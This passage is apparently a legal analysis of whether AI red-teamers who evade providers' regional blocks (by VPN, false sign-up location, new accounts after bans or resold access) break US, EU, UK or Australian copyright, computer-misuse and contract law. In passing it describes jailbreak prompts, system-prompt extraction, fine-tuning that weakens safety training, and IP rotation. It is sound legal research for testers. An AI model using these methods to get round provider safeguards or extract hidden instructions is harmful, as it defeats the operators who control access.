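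The red-teamer has the better argument when the session consists of ordinary text, and the US Copyright Office has doubted that users of hosted systems access a protected work. But the Ninth Circuit dealt with authorship in one sentence and a citation, so *MDY* gives later judges little guidance on how much of the user's experience a company must create. A companion app with artwork, named characters and stories by human writers would be much closer to the game in *MDY*. A tester who evaded that app's location check would be at greater risk than one who sent the same prompts through an API.

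### The separate EU rule for computer programs

In the EU, which directive applies depends on whether the check protects a computer program or another kind of work. Article 6 of the 2001 directive, which the CJEU applied to geo-blocks in *Anne Frank Fonds*, covers the act of circumvention. But the directive's recital 50 leaves technological measures on computer programs exclusively to a separate law, now Directive 2009/24.

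Article 7 of that directive is narrower. It requires member states to provide remedies against people who put circumvention tools into circulation or possess them for commercial purposes, and only if a tool's sole intended purpose is to help remove or circumvent a program's protection. It doesn't require a remedy against someone who merely uses such a tool. If the serving code is the only work behind a location check, a tester who uses a VPN is outside Article 7. The VPN company is probably outside it too, because its service has many other purposes. National law could still go further.

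A provider would therefore prefer to call its service a mixture of a program and other works. The leading case is the CJEU's *Nintendo v PC Box* (2014). Nintendo's consoles refused to run games that lacked a recognition code, and PC Box sold equipment that disabled the check. An Italian court asked whether Article 6 covered Nintendo's system. The CJEU held that a video game is more than a program because its graphics and sounds have a "unique creative value", and that the 2001 directive protects those elements together with the rest of the game. According to SCL's *Game Over for Excessive TPM?*, the Advocate General had argued that such a work should receive "the greater, and not the lesser, protection" when its parts are inseparable.

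A provider could try the same argument with the graphics and text on a chatbot's website, but it would be weaker because these are easy to separate from the model, which works just as well without them through an API. A Nintendo game, by contrast, would have little left without its pictures and sounds. A provider would again have a stronger case if its app were built around an illustrated character.

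*Nintendo* also limits Article 6 to measures that prevent acts needing the rightholder's permission, mainly copying a work, distributing it or communicating it to the public. Sending a prompt is none of these. A streaming service blocks foreign viewers because it has no licence to show them the film, but an AI provider needs no licence from anyone to show its own web page in Shanghai. The provider could reply that an owner may also use technological measures to choose the audience for its own work, a principle the CJEU relied on in *Anne Frank Fonds*. That argument may work for the text and graphics on the page, but not for answers in which the provider has no copyright.

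### Does the Australian exception help someone who never receives a copy?

An Australian provider or tester would face the same problem of identifying the work. In *Take-Two*, a possible copy in the player's own computer was enough of a link with copyright. The provider would also lack that link, because a hosted model runs in the memory of the provider's computers.

If a court found an access control anyway, the region-coding exception probably wouldn't help the tester, because it depends on a copy acquired overseas and she hasn't acquired a copy. Someone who watches American Netflix can argue that Netflix acquired its copy of the film abroad, but a provider that wrote its own software didn't acquire it from anyone. The argument is slightly better where a cloud company runs another firm's model, since the cloud company did acquire its copy from someone else. A court would still have to accept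 that a tester in Melbourne can rely on a copy that belongs to a company in Oregon.

The exception suits downloaded software much better. Suppose an Australian lawfully obtains a copy of an AI program in Singapore, but a regional check stops it from running when she gets home. She is in nearly the same position as a traveller with an American disc, provided a court accepts that running the program counts as playing it. If she has only the model's weights, they would also have to qualify as a computer program.

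Section 10 of Australia's Copyright Act has another exception, for measures on a program embodied in a machine or device, to the extent that they restrict the use of other goods or services with that machine or device. This exception fits Lexmark's printers well. A tester could argue that the code that serves a model is embodied in the provider's server, but the wording more naturally describes a machine that the customer has in front of her.

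### A geo-blocked film and a geo-blocked model

| Question | Film | Hosted model |
|---|---|---|
| Is there a copyright work behind the measure? | Yes, the film. | Yes for the serving code and probably the interface. Doubtful for the weights. Usually no for the answers. |
| Does the measure control access to that work? | Probably in Australia, unless the region-coding exception applies. Yes in the EU if the geo-block is state of the art. | Probably not for the code or weights, which no user reaches. Possibly for an interface or an authored experience. |
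| Does using a VPN bypass the measure? | Undecided, though the CJEU has described it as circumvention. | Undecided for the same reasons. EU law on programs is aimed at the trade in tools, not at the user. |
| Does the user lack the rightholder's authority? | Usually, though different companies may hold the rights in different countries. | Usually, and the provider can prove it more easily. |

An AI provider has a stronger position than a film streaming service only on the question of authority. The streaming service that runs a film's geo-block may not own the film, whereas an AI provider normally owns its software, runs the location check and writes the terms that refuse permission. A user could therefore hardly claim to have misunderstood whose permission she needed.

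The red-teamer's defence is that she never reached a protected work, so its strength depends on what she does after getting past the location check. The defence is good if she only asks the model questions and records the answers. If she also extracts the provider's source code from its servers, she has reached a computer program that copyright clearly protects, and she would need a different defence.

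## Does the US anti-circumvention statute forbid evading a regional block?

A red-teamer who merely uses a VPN or gives a false address to get an account, and then sends the model prompts, probably doesn't violate Section 1201, the US anti-circumvention statute. The best support for this is an October 2024 recommendation from the US Copyright Office, which thought the section was unlikely to cover researchers who open new accounts after a ban, change their IP addresses or write prompts that get past a model's safeguards. But the Office doesn't decide lawsuits, and some courts have read the section more broadly in cases about bots. No known judgment applies it to a location check on an AI service.

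### The definitions in Section 1201(a)(3)

Section 1201(a)(1) forbids circumventing a measure that "effectively controls access to a work". A measure does so if, "in the ordinary course of its operation", it requires a person to apply information, a process or a treatment, with the copyright owner's authority, to reach the work. Circumventing it means descrambling or decrypting a work, or otherwise acting to "avoid, bypass, remove, deactivate, or impair" the measure, without the owner's authority.

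The first definition doesn't depend on how hard the measure is to defeat. A court should therefore look at what an ordinary visitor has to do, and a VPN's ability to fool the check doesn't settle the question. An ordinary visitor's device does supply some information, its IP address, but it sends that address to every website it contacts. A visitor in California does nothing special to get past a geo-block and may not know it exists.

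The provider's better argument relies on the word "process". Its server looks up each user's address before giving access to the model. Users don't have to type anything for this check, but players didn't have to type anything for Warden, Blizzard's anti-bot program, either. According to Chambers' *DMCA Section 1201 Claims* (2026), a survey of recent lawsuits, the Ninth Circuit accepted in *MDY* that Warden required information or a process of this sort.

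An AI provider can easily show that the check has the copyright owner's authority, because the provider runs it in front of its own software. The provider will have more trouble showing that the check controls access to a copyrighted work, but the arguments below assume it has done so.

The verbs in the second definition mostly favour the VPN user. She doesn't remove, deactivate or impair the check, which runs as designed but gets her location wrong. "Avoid" and "bypass" are broader, and people do say that a VPN bypasses a geo-block, but the statute is about avoiding the measure itself. Her request goes through the measure, and she avoids only the refusal. "Bypass" would much better describe someone who reached the model through a server that the provider had forgotten to put behind the check.

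### The 2024 petition for AI research

Every three years the Librarian of Congress can exempt classes of works from the ban on circumvention. The Register of Copyrights, who heads the Copyright Office, advises the Librarian after consulting NTIA, the Commerce Department agency for telecommunications policy. Petitioners must show that the ban is hampering lawful uses of the works, or is likely to hamper them within the next three years.

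In the rulemaking round that ended in 2024, Jonathan Weiss asked for an exemption to let people bypass access controls on generative AI models to research bias. According to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024), HackerOne, the Hacking Policy Council, OpenPolicy and a group of academic researchers wanted it to cover other harmful outputs too. By the end they were asking for an exemption for "good-faith AI trustworthiness research". The Justice Department's computer crime section and Senator Mark Warner wrote to stress the value of such work.

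Three sets of opponents replied: ACT, an association of app developers; the two bodies that license the copy protection on DVDs and Blu-ray discs; and a coalition of film, music, video game and news trade groups. They complained that the proposal was too broad, and the disc licensors feared it might extend to any disc player with AI in it. They also argued that the researchers hadn't identified a lock they needed to break, and that the providers' terms of use were the real obstacle.

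The Register, Shira Perlmutter, largely agreed with that last argument. She considered only AI systems that run on a provider's servers, because the researchers' evidence was about those. She thought their work was valuable and, if it involved any copying that mattered, likely to be fair use. But she concluded that the providers' control over their own platforms was holding the research back, and would keep doing so whatever Section 1201 allowed. She recommended refusing the exemption, and the Library of Congress (2024) adopted rules based on her recommendations, which took effect on 28 October 2024.

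### Accounts, rate limits and guardrails

The researchers described opening new accounts with a different card and phone number, borrowing a colleague's account, and rotating IP addresses. People who evade regional blocks use some of the same methods, but none of the measures in the petition was a regional block.

The U.S. Copyright Office had no doubt that a system that checks passwords or API keys is an access control, so a researcher who hacked into it could break the law. But the researchers wanted to use valid credentials in ways the provider's terms forbade. Most district courts that had considered the question had held that this isn't circumvention, and the Register agreed. She added in a footnote that this did not mean she approved of the conduct.

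A rate limit blocks requests from users who send too many in a short time. The Register thought a rate limit didn't control access under the statute's definition, because it requires people to refrain from applying information. Slowing down when the limit is reached is also not circumvention, and OpenAI's documentation explains how to do it.

Guardrails are the filters, hidden instructions and safety training that keep a model from giving harmful answers. The Register doubted that they control access to anything, because an almost endless variety of prompts gets past them in ordinary use. A "jailbreak" is a prompt that someone writes to get a forbidden answer, and she saw no sign that the system processes it differently from any other prompt. The academics had also mentioned fine-tuning, or further training, which can weaken a model's safety training. She thought fine-tuning was unlikely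 to be circumvention, partly because it can have this effect by accident.

NTIA reached the same conclusions about accounts and rate limits in its letter of advice to the Office, *Exemptions to Permit Circumvention of Access Controls on Copyrighted Works* (2024). It warned that under the opposite reading, anyone who opened a new account after a suspension could be liable under Section 1201, and disputes over terms of service might even become criminal cases. But it thought some jailbreaks could be circumvention, such as when a researcher gets a model to reveal a system prompt that the provider trained it to keep secret, since the prompt may itself be a copyrighted work. The Register disagreed, but NTIA's view is still relevant to a red-teamer who plans to extract a system prompt.

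NTIA and the Register also disagreed about the evidence of harm. NTIA accepted the academics' statements that fear of Section 1201 was deterring research, while the Register wanted a concrete example and found none. In two cases, companies had shut researchers out of their accounts, but neither case involved a threat under Section 1201. One team left Baidu's chatbot Ernie out of its main study, partly because Baidu kept suspending the team's accounts. Midjourney banned a researcher who was investigating whether its image generator reproduced copyrighted pictures. He opened two more accounts and lost both, but still completed the project.

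### Why the refusal was partly reassuring

The Hacking Policy Council and the academics had asked the U.S. Copyright Office to say explicitly if it thought Section 1201 didn't apply to these measures. In that sense they got much of what they wanted. An exemption would have protected only people who met its conditions, such as testing in an environment designed to avoid harm, and a researcher might have had to prove she met them. She doesn't have to do that if the section doesn't apply. The Office also worried that an exemption might imply that everyone outside it was breaking the law.

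The Register's findings offer only limited reassurance because they depend on the record before her, and she often wrote that something was "unlikely" or did not "appear" to be covered. Courts may find her reasoning persuasive, but they don't have to follow it. If a judge disagreed, the researcher would have no exemption to rely on.

The existing exemption for good-faith security research wouldn't help a tester whom the provider of a hosted model excludes because of her country. The exemption covers testing for a "security flaw or vulnerability", and the Register declined to adopt NTIA's suggestion that biased or harmful outputs could count as one. The Register also pointed out that the exemption applies only to lawfully acquired devices or to systems whose owner or operator has authorised the research. The excluded tester doesn't have that authorisation, so the exemption wouldn't cover her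 even if she were looking for a conventional security flaw. It is more useful to someone who runs a lawfully acquired program on her own computer.

The Register might also be unreceptive to a future petition about regional blocks. She said she would have "significant reservations" about an exemption meant mainly for servers that researchers have no legal right to use. She was concerned about what unwanted use would cost the companies that offer free or cheap access to models.

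### The finding on IP addresses and *CouponCabin*

The Register's comment on rotating IP addresses comes closest to a ruling on VPNs. She said the technique "does not appear to involve the circumvention of an effective control". But she was discussing rate limits, where users change addresses so that the system doesn't count all their requests together, and she called the record thin. The Hacking Policy Council had mentioned the technique only briefly, and the article it cited didn't discuss it. Her finding therefore depends heavily on the one court decision she cited.

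In *CouponCabin LLC v. Savings.com, Inc.* (2016), a case in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Indiana, a website offering free shopping coupons sued several competitors for copying its listings. CouponCabin said it had hired a security company that blocked all traffic from the cloud companies and internet providers the competitors used most. This also shut out some legitimate visitors. The competitors allegedly kept copying the listings through other servers and internet providers, some of them outside the United States.

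Judge Theresa Springmann dismissed the Section 1201 claim because the site was still open to anyone whose provider wasn't on the blocked list. She quoted *Lexmark*'s comparison with a house that has a lock on only one door. Visitors didn't have to apply information or a process to get in, "e.g., by providing a password". She didn't need to decide whether circumvention must be connected with infringement, which American courts disagree about.

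The facts closely resemble evading a geo-block. CouponCabin refused connections from certain addresses, and its competitors connected from others instead. But the decision carries limited weight because it comes from a single trial judge who was deciding only whether CouponCabin's allegations could support a claim, and she gave the company 14 days to try again. She also allowed its separate claim under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act to proceed, so the competitors hadn't shown that their conduct was lawful.

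Lawyers are still arguing over the case. Amazon (2026) cited it when it asked a court to dismiss a scraping lawsuit, and Ted Entertainment (2026), one of the video creators suing over such scraping, addressed it when opposing Apple's motion to dismiss.

### Does a country-wide block leave a door open?

CouponCabin's block had gaps even for people who weren't trying to evade it. Someone in Indiana whose office network was blocked could open the site on her home connection. A country-wide block is more thorough, because a tester in Shanghai who changes internet providers still has a Chinese address. Her only way in is to use an address from another country, and it is odd to call that route open when the provider is trying to close it.

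In *Lexmark*, everyone who bought a printer could use the unlocked route, whereas a geo-block leaves that route open only to people in countries the provider allows. This difference is the provider's best reason for a court not to follow *CouponCabin*. A provider that admits only listed countries has a better argument than one that blocks a few and admits the rest, because it refuses access by default.

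But Springmann also considered what the measure required of the people it let in, not only how many it shut out. A geo-block requires no more of a visitor in California than CouponCabin's block required of a visitor in Indiana. On this reading, a geo-block falls outside the definition however many countries it covers, because no visitor has to supply a key. That seems the more natural reading of a statute that refers to "the application of information", though a judge who followed *MDY* could call the address lookup a process and reach the opposite result.

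An American judge doesn't weigh proportionality, whereas the CJEU did when it accepted in *Anne Frank Fonds* that a geo-block can be effective even though a VPN defeats it. Adding thousands of VPN addresses to its blocked list may improve the provider's position in Europe, but it still doesn't require anyone to apply information to gain access. Asking every user for a code sent to a local phone number would help the provider more in an American court.

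Most providers of hosted models already require a password or an API key as well as an acceptable IP address, so a court that looked at the whole sign-in system would probably find an effective access control. *CouponCabin* wouldn't help the tester in that case. She would have to argue that logging in with an account the provider gave her isn't circumvention.

### A false statement of location at sign-up

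The leading case for that argument is *I.M.S. v Berkshire*, which a federal court in New York decided in 2004. Berkshire got into a competitor's web service with somebody else's password. The judge held that the password system effectively controlled access, but that Berkshire hadn't circumvented it, because entering a genuine password didn't bypass the system in its "gatekeeping capacity".

The U.S. Copyright Office lists several later decisions on the same side. In *Dish Network v World Cable* (2012), the court held that getting access by deception "is not the type of 'circumvention' that Congress intended to combat". In *iSpot.tv v Teyfukova* (2023), a California court required "some manipulation of the technological measure at hand", not just the transfer of a username and password.

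The Office wrote that "most" district courts take this view, but the exceptions include a court in northern California, where the large American AI companies are based. In *Actuate v IBM* (2010), that court declined to follow *I.M.S.* and held that using a password without permission can be circumvention. It reasoned that the statute covers avoiding a measure "without the authority of the copyright owner", and a person who uses someone else's password has no such authority. The *I.M.S.* view seems better, because the verbs in the definition would add little if lack of authority were enough, but neither decision binds other judges.

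Suppose a red-teamer in Shanghai gets an account by telling a provider that she lives in Singapore and giving a Singapore billing address. On the majority view, her lie isn't circumvention. Her position is somewhat better than Berkshire's, since the provider issued the password to her and not to someone else. The same reasoning applies to the tester in Paris who conceals that her employer belongs to a Shanghai company. The provider may have a good breach-of-contract claim against either of them, and a forged identity document could lead to much more serious trouble.

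These cases apply less clearly to a VPN. Using one resembles making a false statement, because it gives the provider's system a genuine IP address that leads to a wrong conclusion about the user's location. But the judge in *I.M.S.* stressed that the plaintiff itself had generated the password, whereas no provider issues VPN addresses to its users. In *Channel One Russia v Infomir* (2017), another New York judge contrasted "deceptive" methods with a defendant's use of "its own technology". A provider could argue that a tester who uses a VPN is using technology, which goes further than lying. The tester could reply that the VPN only carries the false information and does nothing to the check. Her reply seems stronger, but the dispute would not arise if the provider relied only on what she typed and never checked her IP address.

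The credential cases also affect the transfer stations, which log in to Claude with real accounts. If logging in this way isn't circumvention, a station isn't supplying a circumvention service either, even if its business is plainly to get round the provider's restrictions. It would be different if the station had broken into the provider's servers. NTIA said similar acts could still be circumvention, such as guessing the password to a suspended account by brute force or hacking a server to restore the account.

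### Cases about bots and scrapers

Several courts have been more willing to protect measures that keep software out. In *Ticketmaster v RMG* (2007), a Californian court held that a CAPTCHA, a puzzle designed to tell people from programs, can be an access control because visitors have to apply information to solve it before they can continue. Chambers wonders whether CAPTCHAs will still qualify as AI agents get better at solving them. The case is weaker for a location check, which requires no input from the visitor, and stronger for an identity check at sign-up.

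*Yout v RIAA* (2022) is harder to reconcile with *CouponCabin*. Yout made software for saving YouTube videos and sought a ruling that the software was lawful, but a court in Connecticut dismissed its case. The judge relied partly on the absence of a download button and on the need to change a value in the video's address, even though a user could do this in an ordinary Chrome browser. On this reasoning, a measure can be effective even if it is easy to get around. Yout's appeal was still pending in May 2026.

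By then, creators and companies had filed more than twenty lawsuits over the automated downloading of YouTube videos and other web data. Many of the claims concern YouTube's "rolling cipher", a changing code that protects the video files. Judges in *Cordova v Huneault* and *Sony Music v Uncharted Labs* allowed such claims to proceed in early 2026. Law360 reports that judges also refused to dismiss a suit against ByteDance in California (*ByteDance Can't Shake YouTubers' AI Video Copyright Suit*) and one against Runway in New York (*Runway AI Must Face Video Scraping DMCA Suit, Judge Says*).

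Most of the defendants in these rulings are AI companies, but the rulings give little guidance about people who use AI services. The videos are plainly copyright works, and the defendants allegedly downloaded copies of them. The judges decided only that the claims were plausible enough to continue. Some of the pending complaints allege that rotating IP addresses is circumvention. Chambers reported in May 2026 that courts had yet to resolve this, and that the answer may depend on whether the statute covers a general security tool that nobody installed to protect copyright. The argument that it doesn't would help a red-teamer, since Anthropic's stated reasons for its ownership rule have little to do with copyright.

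Other recent decisions have been narrower. In *Ziff Davis v OpenAI*, a New York judge held in December 2025 that it isn't circumvention to ignore robots.txt, a file that websites use to ask automated visitors to stay away from certain pages. He compared the file to a "keep off the grass" sign. A published list of supported countries is the same sort of sign, but a geo-block goes further because it turns people away.

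The most useful decision for testers of hosted models may be *Google v SerpApi*. Google used a system called SearchGuard to keep bots away from its search results, and sued SerpApi for bypassing the system and selling the results. PPC Land's *Google loses DMCA bid to treat search scraping like DVD piracy* reports that Google sued SerpApi both for circumventing SearchGuard and for supplying a circumvention service. The court dismissed both claims on 20 July 2026. The judge wrote that SearchGuard "cannot be said to effectively control access" where a results page has no copyrighted content, as quoted in Search Engine World's *In a Win for SEO’s and Webmasters, Googles’ SERPAPI “Scraping” Lawsuit Tossed*. That part of the dismissal was permanent. Google could amend its claims about pages with licensed images, but had to allege that the images' owners had authorised SearchGuard to protect them.

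A chatbot's answer usually has no human author, so on this reasoning a check that restricts access only to answers would fall outside Section 1201. The provider could argue that its check also controls access to its software, its interface, or passages in the answers that it has licensed from a publisher. *Reddit v SerpApi* supports the argument about licensed passages. Reddit had also sued SerpApi, because Google's results include Reddit posts. According to Loeb & Loeb's *Reddit v. SerpApi LLC* (2026), the court held that a copyright holder need only have broadly authorised measures to control access, not the particular measure that the defendant circumvented, and that Reddit's agreement with Google plausibly did so. An AI company with a similar agreement could make the same argument about a newspaper's articles.

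Mike Masnick criticized Reddit's suit in Techdirt's *dmca 1201*, arguing that Reddit's users own the copyright in their posts and that SerpApi was scraping Google. He is right that the claim takes Section 1201 far from its origins. *Anti-Circumvention Laws Raise the Cost of Knowledge* (Stoltz, 2026) adds that researchers and journalists need new tools to make sense of the volume of material online. If courts accept anti-bot systems as access controls, people who build and use those tools could be liable even when they study pages anyone can read.

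### The 2027 rulemaking

Researchers can try again for an exemption in the round that ends in 2027. According to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* (2026), the Office issued its notice of proposed rulemaking on 28 October 2026. The Register intends to recommend renewing every existing exemption except the one for repairing medical devices. Opponents have challenged that exemption, and she will reconsider it as a new petition. The security-research exemption should therefore continue until October 2030 and still cover only research that the owner or operator has authorised.

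The notice sorts the new petitions, together with the medical one, into ten classes. The Office's overview doesn't list them all, and it mentions none for AI research. Anyone who wants to comment should check the notice itself, because time is short:

- supporters' first comments are due on 7 December 2026;
- opponents' comments are due on 22 February 2027;
- replies are due on 22 March 2027.

The deadline for new petitions was 24 August 2026. If none of the ten classes covers AI research, the next chance for an exemption will probably come in the following three-year round.

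One petition does concern regional blocks, but on anime rather than AI models. Van der Sar reports in *Funimation Shutdown Fuels Push for DMCA Exemption to Legally Rip Anime Content* that Zakaria Zerhouane wants permission to bypass disc encryption and the "geo-locking" on streaming platforms. The exemption would let people preserve, for personal and noncommercial use, anime that American streaming services have removed or whose distributors have closed. The Copyright Office has grouped his request with five others about replacement copies, and it notes that the Register has repeatedly refused exemptions for copying works into new formats.

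Zerhouane's petition assumes that a geo-lock is an access control, and nobody may challenge that assumption. His opponents are likely to be rightsholders, who have no reason to argue that their own geo-locks lack legal protection. NTIA complained of this problem in 2024 and urged the Office to state clearly when a measure falls outside the statute. The Office has asked commenters which copy protections are involved, so it may address whether a geo-lock controls access. If it found that a geo-lock doesn't, its reasoning would help anyone who evades a location check on an AI model. But it could easily refuse the petition on other grounds. Even if it recommended the exemption, this would cover only the act of bypassing geo-locks on anime, and the ban on supplying circumvention tools would remain.

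## Can evading a regional block break computer-access, contract or export law?

Evading a regional block can break all three, but the risks differ widely. It nearly always breaches the provider's terms, and the provider usually responds by closing the account. In the United States, it becomes a plausible computer-access offence once the provider has personally told the user to stay out and she gets back in another way. Export controls rarely affect someone who only sends prompts. Sanctions, which carry the heaviest penalties, can affect her if she is in a country such as Iran.

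### What "without authorization" means in the United States

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) forbids obtaining information by accessing a computer "without authorization" or by exceeding authorised access. It covers almost any computer connected to the internet. A model's answers count as information, so the provider doesn't need to identify a copyright work, which Section 1201 would require. The provider still has to show that the user lacked authorisation, but Congress never defined that word.

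The Supreme Court narrowed the Act in *Van Buren v United States* (2021). Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, took money to look up a licence plate in a police database. His department let him use the database, but only for police work. By six votes to three, the Court held that he hadn't exceeded his authorised access. Under its "gates-up-or-down" test, a person either can or cannot enter a system, or a part of it, and his reasons for entering don't matter. In a footnote, the Court left open whether only a technical barrier can bar entry or whether a contract or policy can too.

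That footnote matters for regional restrictions because some are enforced by code and others only by terms of service. If only code can close the gate, a tester in Shanghai who uses a VPN faces a closed gate, because the geo-block blocks her ordinary connection. A tester in Paris whose employer belongs to a Shanghai company does not, because only Anthropic's terms exclude her.

The Ninth Circuit applied *Van Buren* in *hiQ Labs v LinkedIn* (2022). hiQ collected data from LinkedIn profiles that anyone could read without logging in, and continued after LinkedIn sent a cease-and-desist letter. The court thought the CFAA probably didn't apply, because nobody needs authorisation to read a page open to the public. It said a person acts without authorisation when she gets around a computer's "generally applicable rules regarding access permissions, such as username and password requirements".

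Both a provider and a tester could use that sentence. The provider would argue that a list of supported countries, enforced by a geo-block, is a generally applicable rule about who may enter. The tester would argue that the court had passwords in mind, and that she got hers from the provider. Her argument would be stronger for a chatbot that requires no account, since that is more like a public LinkedIn profile.

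### Coming back after a ban

In *Craigslist v 3Taps* (2013), Craigslist sent 3Taps a cease-and-desist letter and blocked its IP addresses because it was copying classified advertisements from the site. 3Taps got around the block by using other addresses and proxy servers. Judge Charles Breyer, of a federal trial court in California, let the CFAA claim proceed, reasoning that Craigslist had clearly withdrawn its permission and that the only rule a banned user has to follow is to stay away. *hiQ* has since weakened the decision because the advertisements were open to everyone. That objection has less force against a provider whose model requires a login.

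*Facebook v Power Ventures* (2016), which involved a login, is the more important precedent. Power ran a website that gathered people's social media accounts in one place, and Facebook users gave it permission to enter theirs. When Facebook sent a cease-and-desist letter and blocked Power's IP address, Power switched to other addresses. The Ninth Circuit held that Power acted without authorisation from the time it received the letter, and that "technological gamesmanship" did not excuse it from liability.

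In the same judgment, the court held that breaching a website's terms of use is not enough for liability under the CFAA. It added in a footnote that merely getting around an IP block isn't enough either, because a blocked user may not know that the site has withdrawn permission, or may think the site meant to block someone else who shares her IP address.

A geo-block is less ambiguous than the block in that footnote if it displays a message that the service isn't available in the user's country. A tester who sees the message can't claim to have mistaken the block for a technical fault. But the message is addressed to everyone in the country and doesn't revoke any permission she in particular had, so it is closer to a published term than to Facebook's letter. A court could decide either way, though the tester's argument seems somewhat better.

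Several facts make unauthorised access more likely:

- the provider closed her account or wrote to tell her not to return;
- she came back through a new account, another address or an intermediary;
- she used credentials that the provider had issued to somebody else;
- she reached a part of the system that no customer may enter.

In *United States v Nosal* (2016), the Ninth Circuit upheld the conviction of a man whose associates used a current employee's password to get into his former employer's database after the company had revoked their own access. A banned tester who borrows a colleague's login, or buys access through a transfer station, is in a similar position. A tester who has never been banned is in a better position, because no provider has revoked her access.

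A provider might argue that permission obtained by lying about one's location isn't valid. The Ninth Circuit accepted a version of this argument in *Theofel v Farey-Jones* (2004), where a litigant obtained a company's emails through a plainly invalid subpoena. The court borrowed from the law of trespass, under which someone who enters a house by posing as a meter reader is a trespasser. But not every lie makes someone a trespasser. Another appeals court gave the example of a restaurant critic who hides her profession when she orders a meal. A red-teamer who sends prompts and pays the normal price looks more like the critic, although a provider that excludes a country for security reasons would say that her location was essential to its permission.

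To sue under the CFAA, a company normally has to show at least $5,000 of loss within a year. Time that staff spend investigating can count towards this, as it did for Facebook in *Power Ventures*, which makes the threshold easier to meet. The trial court later awarded Facebook about $79,640. A first criminal offence of obtaining information without authorisation carries up to one year in prison, or up to five years if the offender wanted commercial gain or was furthering another crime or civil wrong.

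The CFAA also makes it a fraud offence to use unauthorised access to obtain something of value by deceit. The offence does not apply if the offender obtained only the use of the computer and that use was worth no more than $5,000 in a year. A tester with one cheap subscription should be well below that limit, but a company running thousands of false accounts may exceed it.

### The Justice Department's policy on research

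The researchers in *Sandvig v Barr* wanted to create fictitious profiles on job sites, in breach of the sites' terms, to find out whether the sites' algorithms discriminated. In 2020, before *Van Buren*, a federal court in Washington concluded that this wouldn't violate the CFAA. The Justice Department adopted much the same position in May 2022, when it instructed federal prosecutors not to charge people merely for breaking a website's terms. Its policy gives fictional accounts on hiring and housing sites as an example.

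Under the policy, prosecutors should also decline cases of good-faith security research. To qualify, the researcher must access the computer solely to test, investigate or correct a "security flaw or vulnerability", do so in a way designed to avoid harm, and use what she learns mainly to make that class of device or service safer. Someone who finds a flaw and demands money to keep quiet about it doesn't qualify.

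A red-teamer who makes a model leak another customer's data is clearly looking for a vulnerability. Under the Justice Department's policy, it is less clear whether a political bias, or a tendency to give bad medical advice, is a "security flaw". The policy's wording resembles the security-research exemption from Section 1201, which the Copyright Office declined to extend to harmful outputs. But the policy doesn't require the owner's permission, so a tester whom the provider excludes could still benefit from it.

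The policy guides federal prosecutors, but it isn't a defence she could raise in court, and the department can change it. It doesn't bind private companies, foreign governments or state prosecutors, who have their own computer-crime statutes. Once a provider has revoked her access in an unambiguous written notice that she received and understood, the policy treats her as unauthorised from then on. Such a notice therefore weakens her position with prosecutors as well as in a civil suit.

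### The United Kingdom, Australia and the EU

Section 1 of the UK's Computer Misuse Act 1990 makes it an offence to cause a computer to perform any function with intent to get access to a program or data, if the person knows that the access is unauthorised. Access is unauthorised if the person lacks the consent of someone entitled to control "access of the kind in question". The Act counts running a program as access to it. A prompt makes the provider's software run, so the user has "access" under the Act even though she never sees the code. Not seeing the code gave her a good argument under copyright law, but it doesn't help her here.

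Section 1 of the UK's Computer Misuse Act 1990 does not require a red-teamer to defeat a security measure. A prosecutor could argue that the provider consents to use only from supported countries, and that she knew this because a message told her so. She could answer that the provider knowingly gave her an account. No known British case decides whether a condition about location limits consent in this way, but the section's wording favours a prosecutor more than American case law does.

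Good motives don't prevent a conviction, though they can help at sentencing. In 2005 a London court convicted Daniel Cuthbert, a security consultant, and fined him £400. He had donated to a tsunami appeal online, worried that the site was fraudulent, and typed an address into his browser to test it. The maximum sentence for the offence is now two years in prison.

The British security industry has campaigned for years for a public-interest defence to the Computer Misuse Act. The Home Office began reviewing the Act in 2021, and in December 2025 the security minister, Dan Jarvis, said the government was considering a defence for researchers who find and report vulnerabilities within set safeguards. Parliament does not appear to have enacted one as of early December 2026. Such a defence might cover a tester who looks for ways to steal data through a model, but could easily exclude one who studies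 the model's answers.

Australia's equivalent offence, section 478.1 of the Criminal Code, applies only to "restricted data", meaning data behind an access control system. A hosted model that requires a login probably qualifies. The person must intend the access and know it is unauthorised, but an ulterior purpose alone does not make access unauthorised. A tester with a valid account is therefore fairly safe if she hides only that she is a red-teamer. If she also hides her location, the prosecution could argue that she was never entitled to the account, and the rule about purpose wouldn't help her. The maximum sentence is again two years.

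The EU's standard is the narrowest. Article 3 of Directive 2013/40 requires member states to punish intentional access "without right" when the offender commits it "by infringing a security measure", but lets them exclude minor cases. Under recital 17, breaching a user policy or terms of service should not lead to criminal liability if that breach is the only reason the access was unauthorised. So an employee who conceals who owns her company should be outside the directive. Whether a VPN user is covered depends on whether a geo-block is a security measure. The directive doesn't define the term, and *Anne Frank Fonds* doesn't settle the question, since a measure can restrict access to copyright works without being meant to secure a computer. National laws can be stricter than the directive.

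### What a provider can claim for breach of contract

A provider can close an account without relying on any of these statutes. Anthropic's consumer terms let it suspend or terminate access without notice if it believes a user has breached them, and a subscriber who loses access for a breach gets no refund. Anthropic may also delete the account's prompts and answers, so a tester who kept her only records there could lose them. It reserves the right to pass information about users, including their prompts, to law enforcement.

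The consumer terms also ban using bots or scripts on the website, so a red-teamer who automates hundreds of test prompts there may breach them even from a supported country. API customers have separate commercial terms.

If the provider wanted money as well, it would have to prove a loss. A user in an unsupported country who pays the same monthly fee as everyone else has given the provider what it would have earned from a permitted customer. California law, which governs Anthropic's terms, allows no contract damages unless they are "clearly ascertainable in both their nature and origin". The provider could try to recover:

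- the price of services she got through free credit or a stolen card;
- the cost of computing that went well beyond what her subscription paid for;
- the cost of investigating her, if a court accepted that the breach caused it;
- profits it lost to a rival model that she trained on its answers.

The first three are usually small for a single tester. The last could be very large, but it concerns distillation more than location, and the provider would struggle to show which answers lost it which sales. Anthropic's stated fear that Chinese firms may share its technology with intelligence services is even harder to value in money.

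Anthropic tries to get round this problem in its terms, under which a user agrees that breaching the rules on use would cause irreparable harm, that an injunction is the best remedy, and that Anthropic need not prove actual damage or post a bond to get one. American courts don't consider themselves bound by such clauses and usually want some evidence of harm. An injunction would also only order the user to stop, and the provider can often stop her by closing her account. An injunction is more useful against a business that keeps opening new accounts, because disobeying a court order is contempt.

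Another clause requires users to reimburse Anthropic for losses and legal fees arising from a breach or alleged breach, though Californian courts often read such clauses as covering only third-party claims. Consumer law in other countries may invalidate some of these provisions. If Anthropic closes a tester's account by mistake, a different clause limits what it owes her to the last six months' fees or $100, whichever is more.

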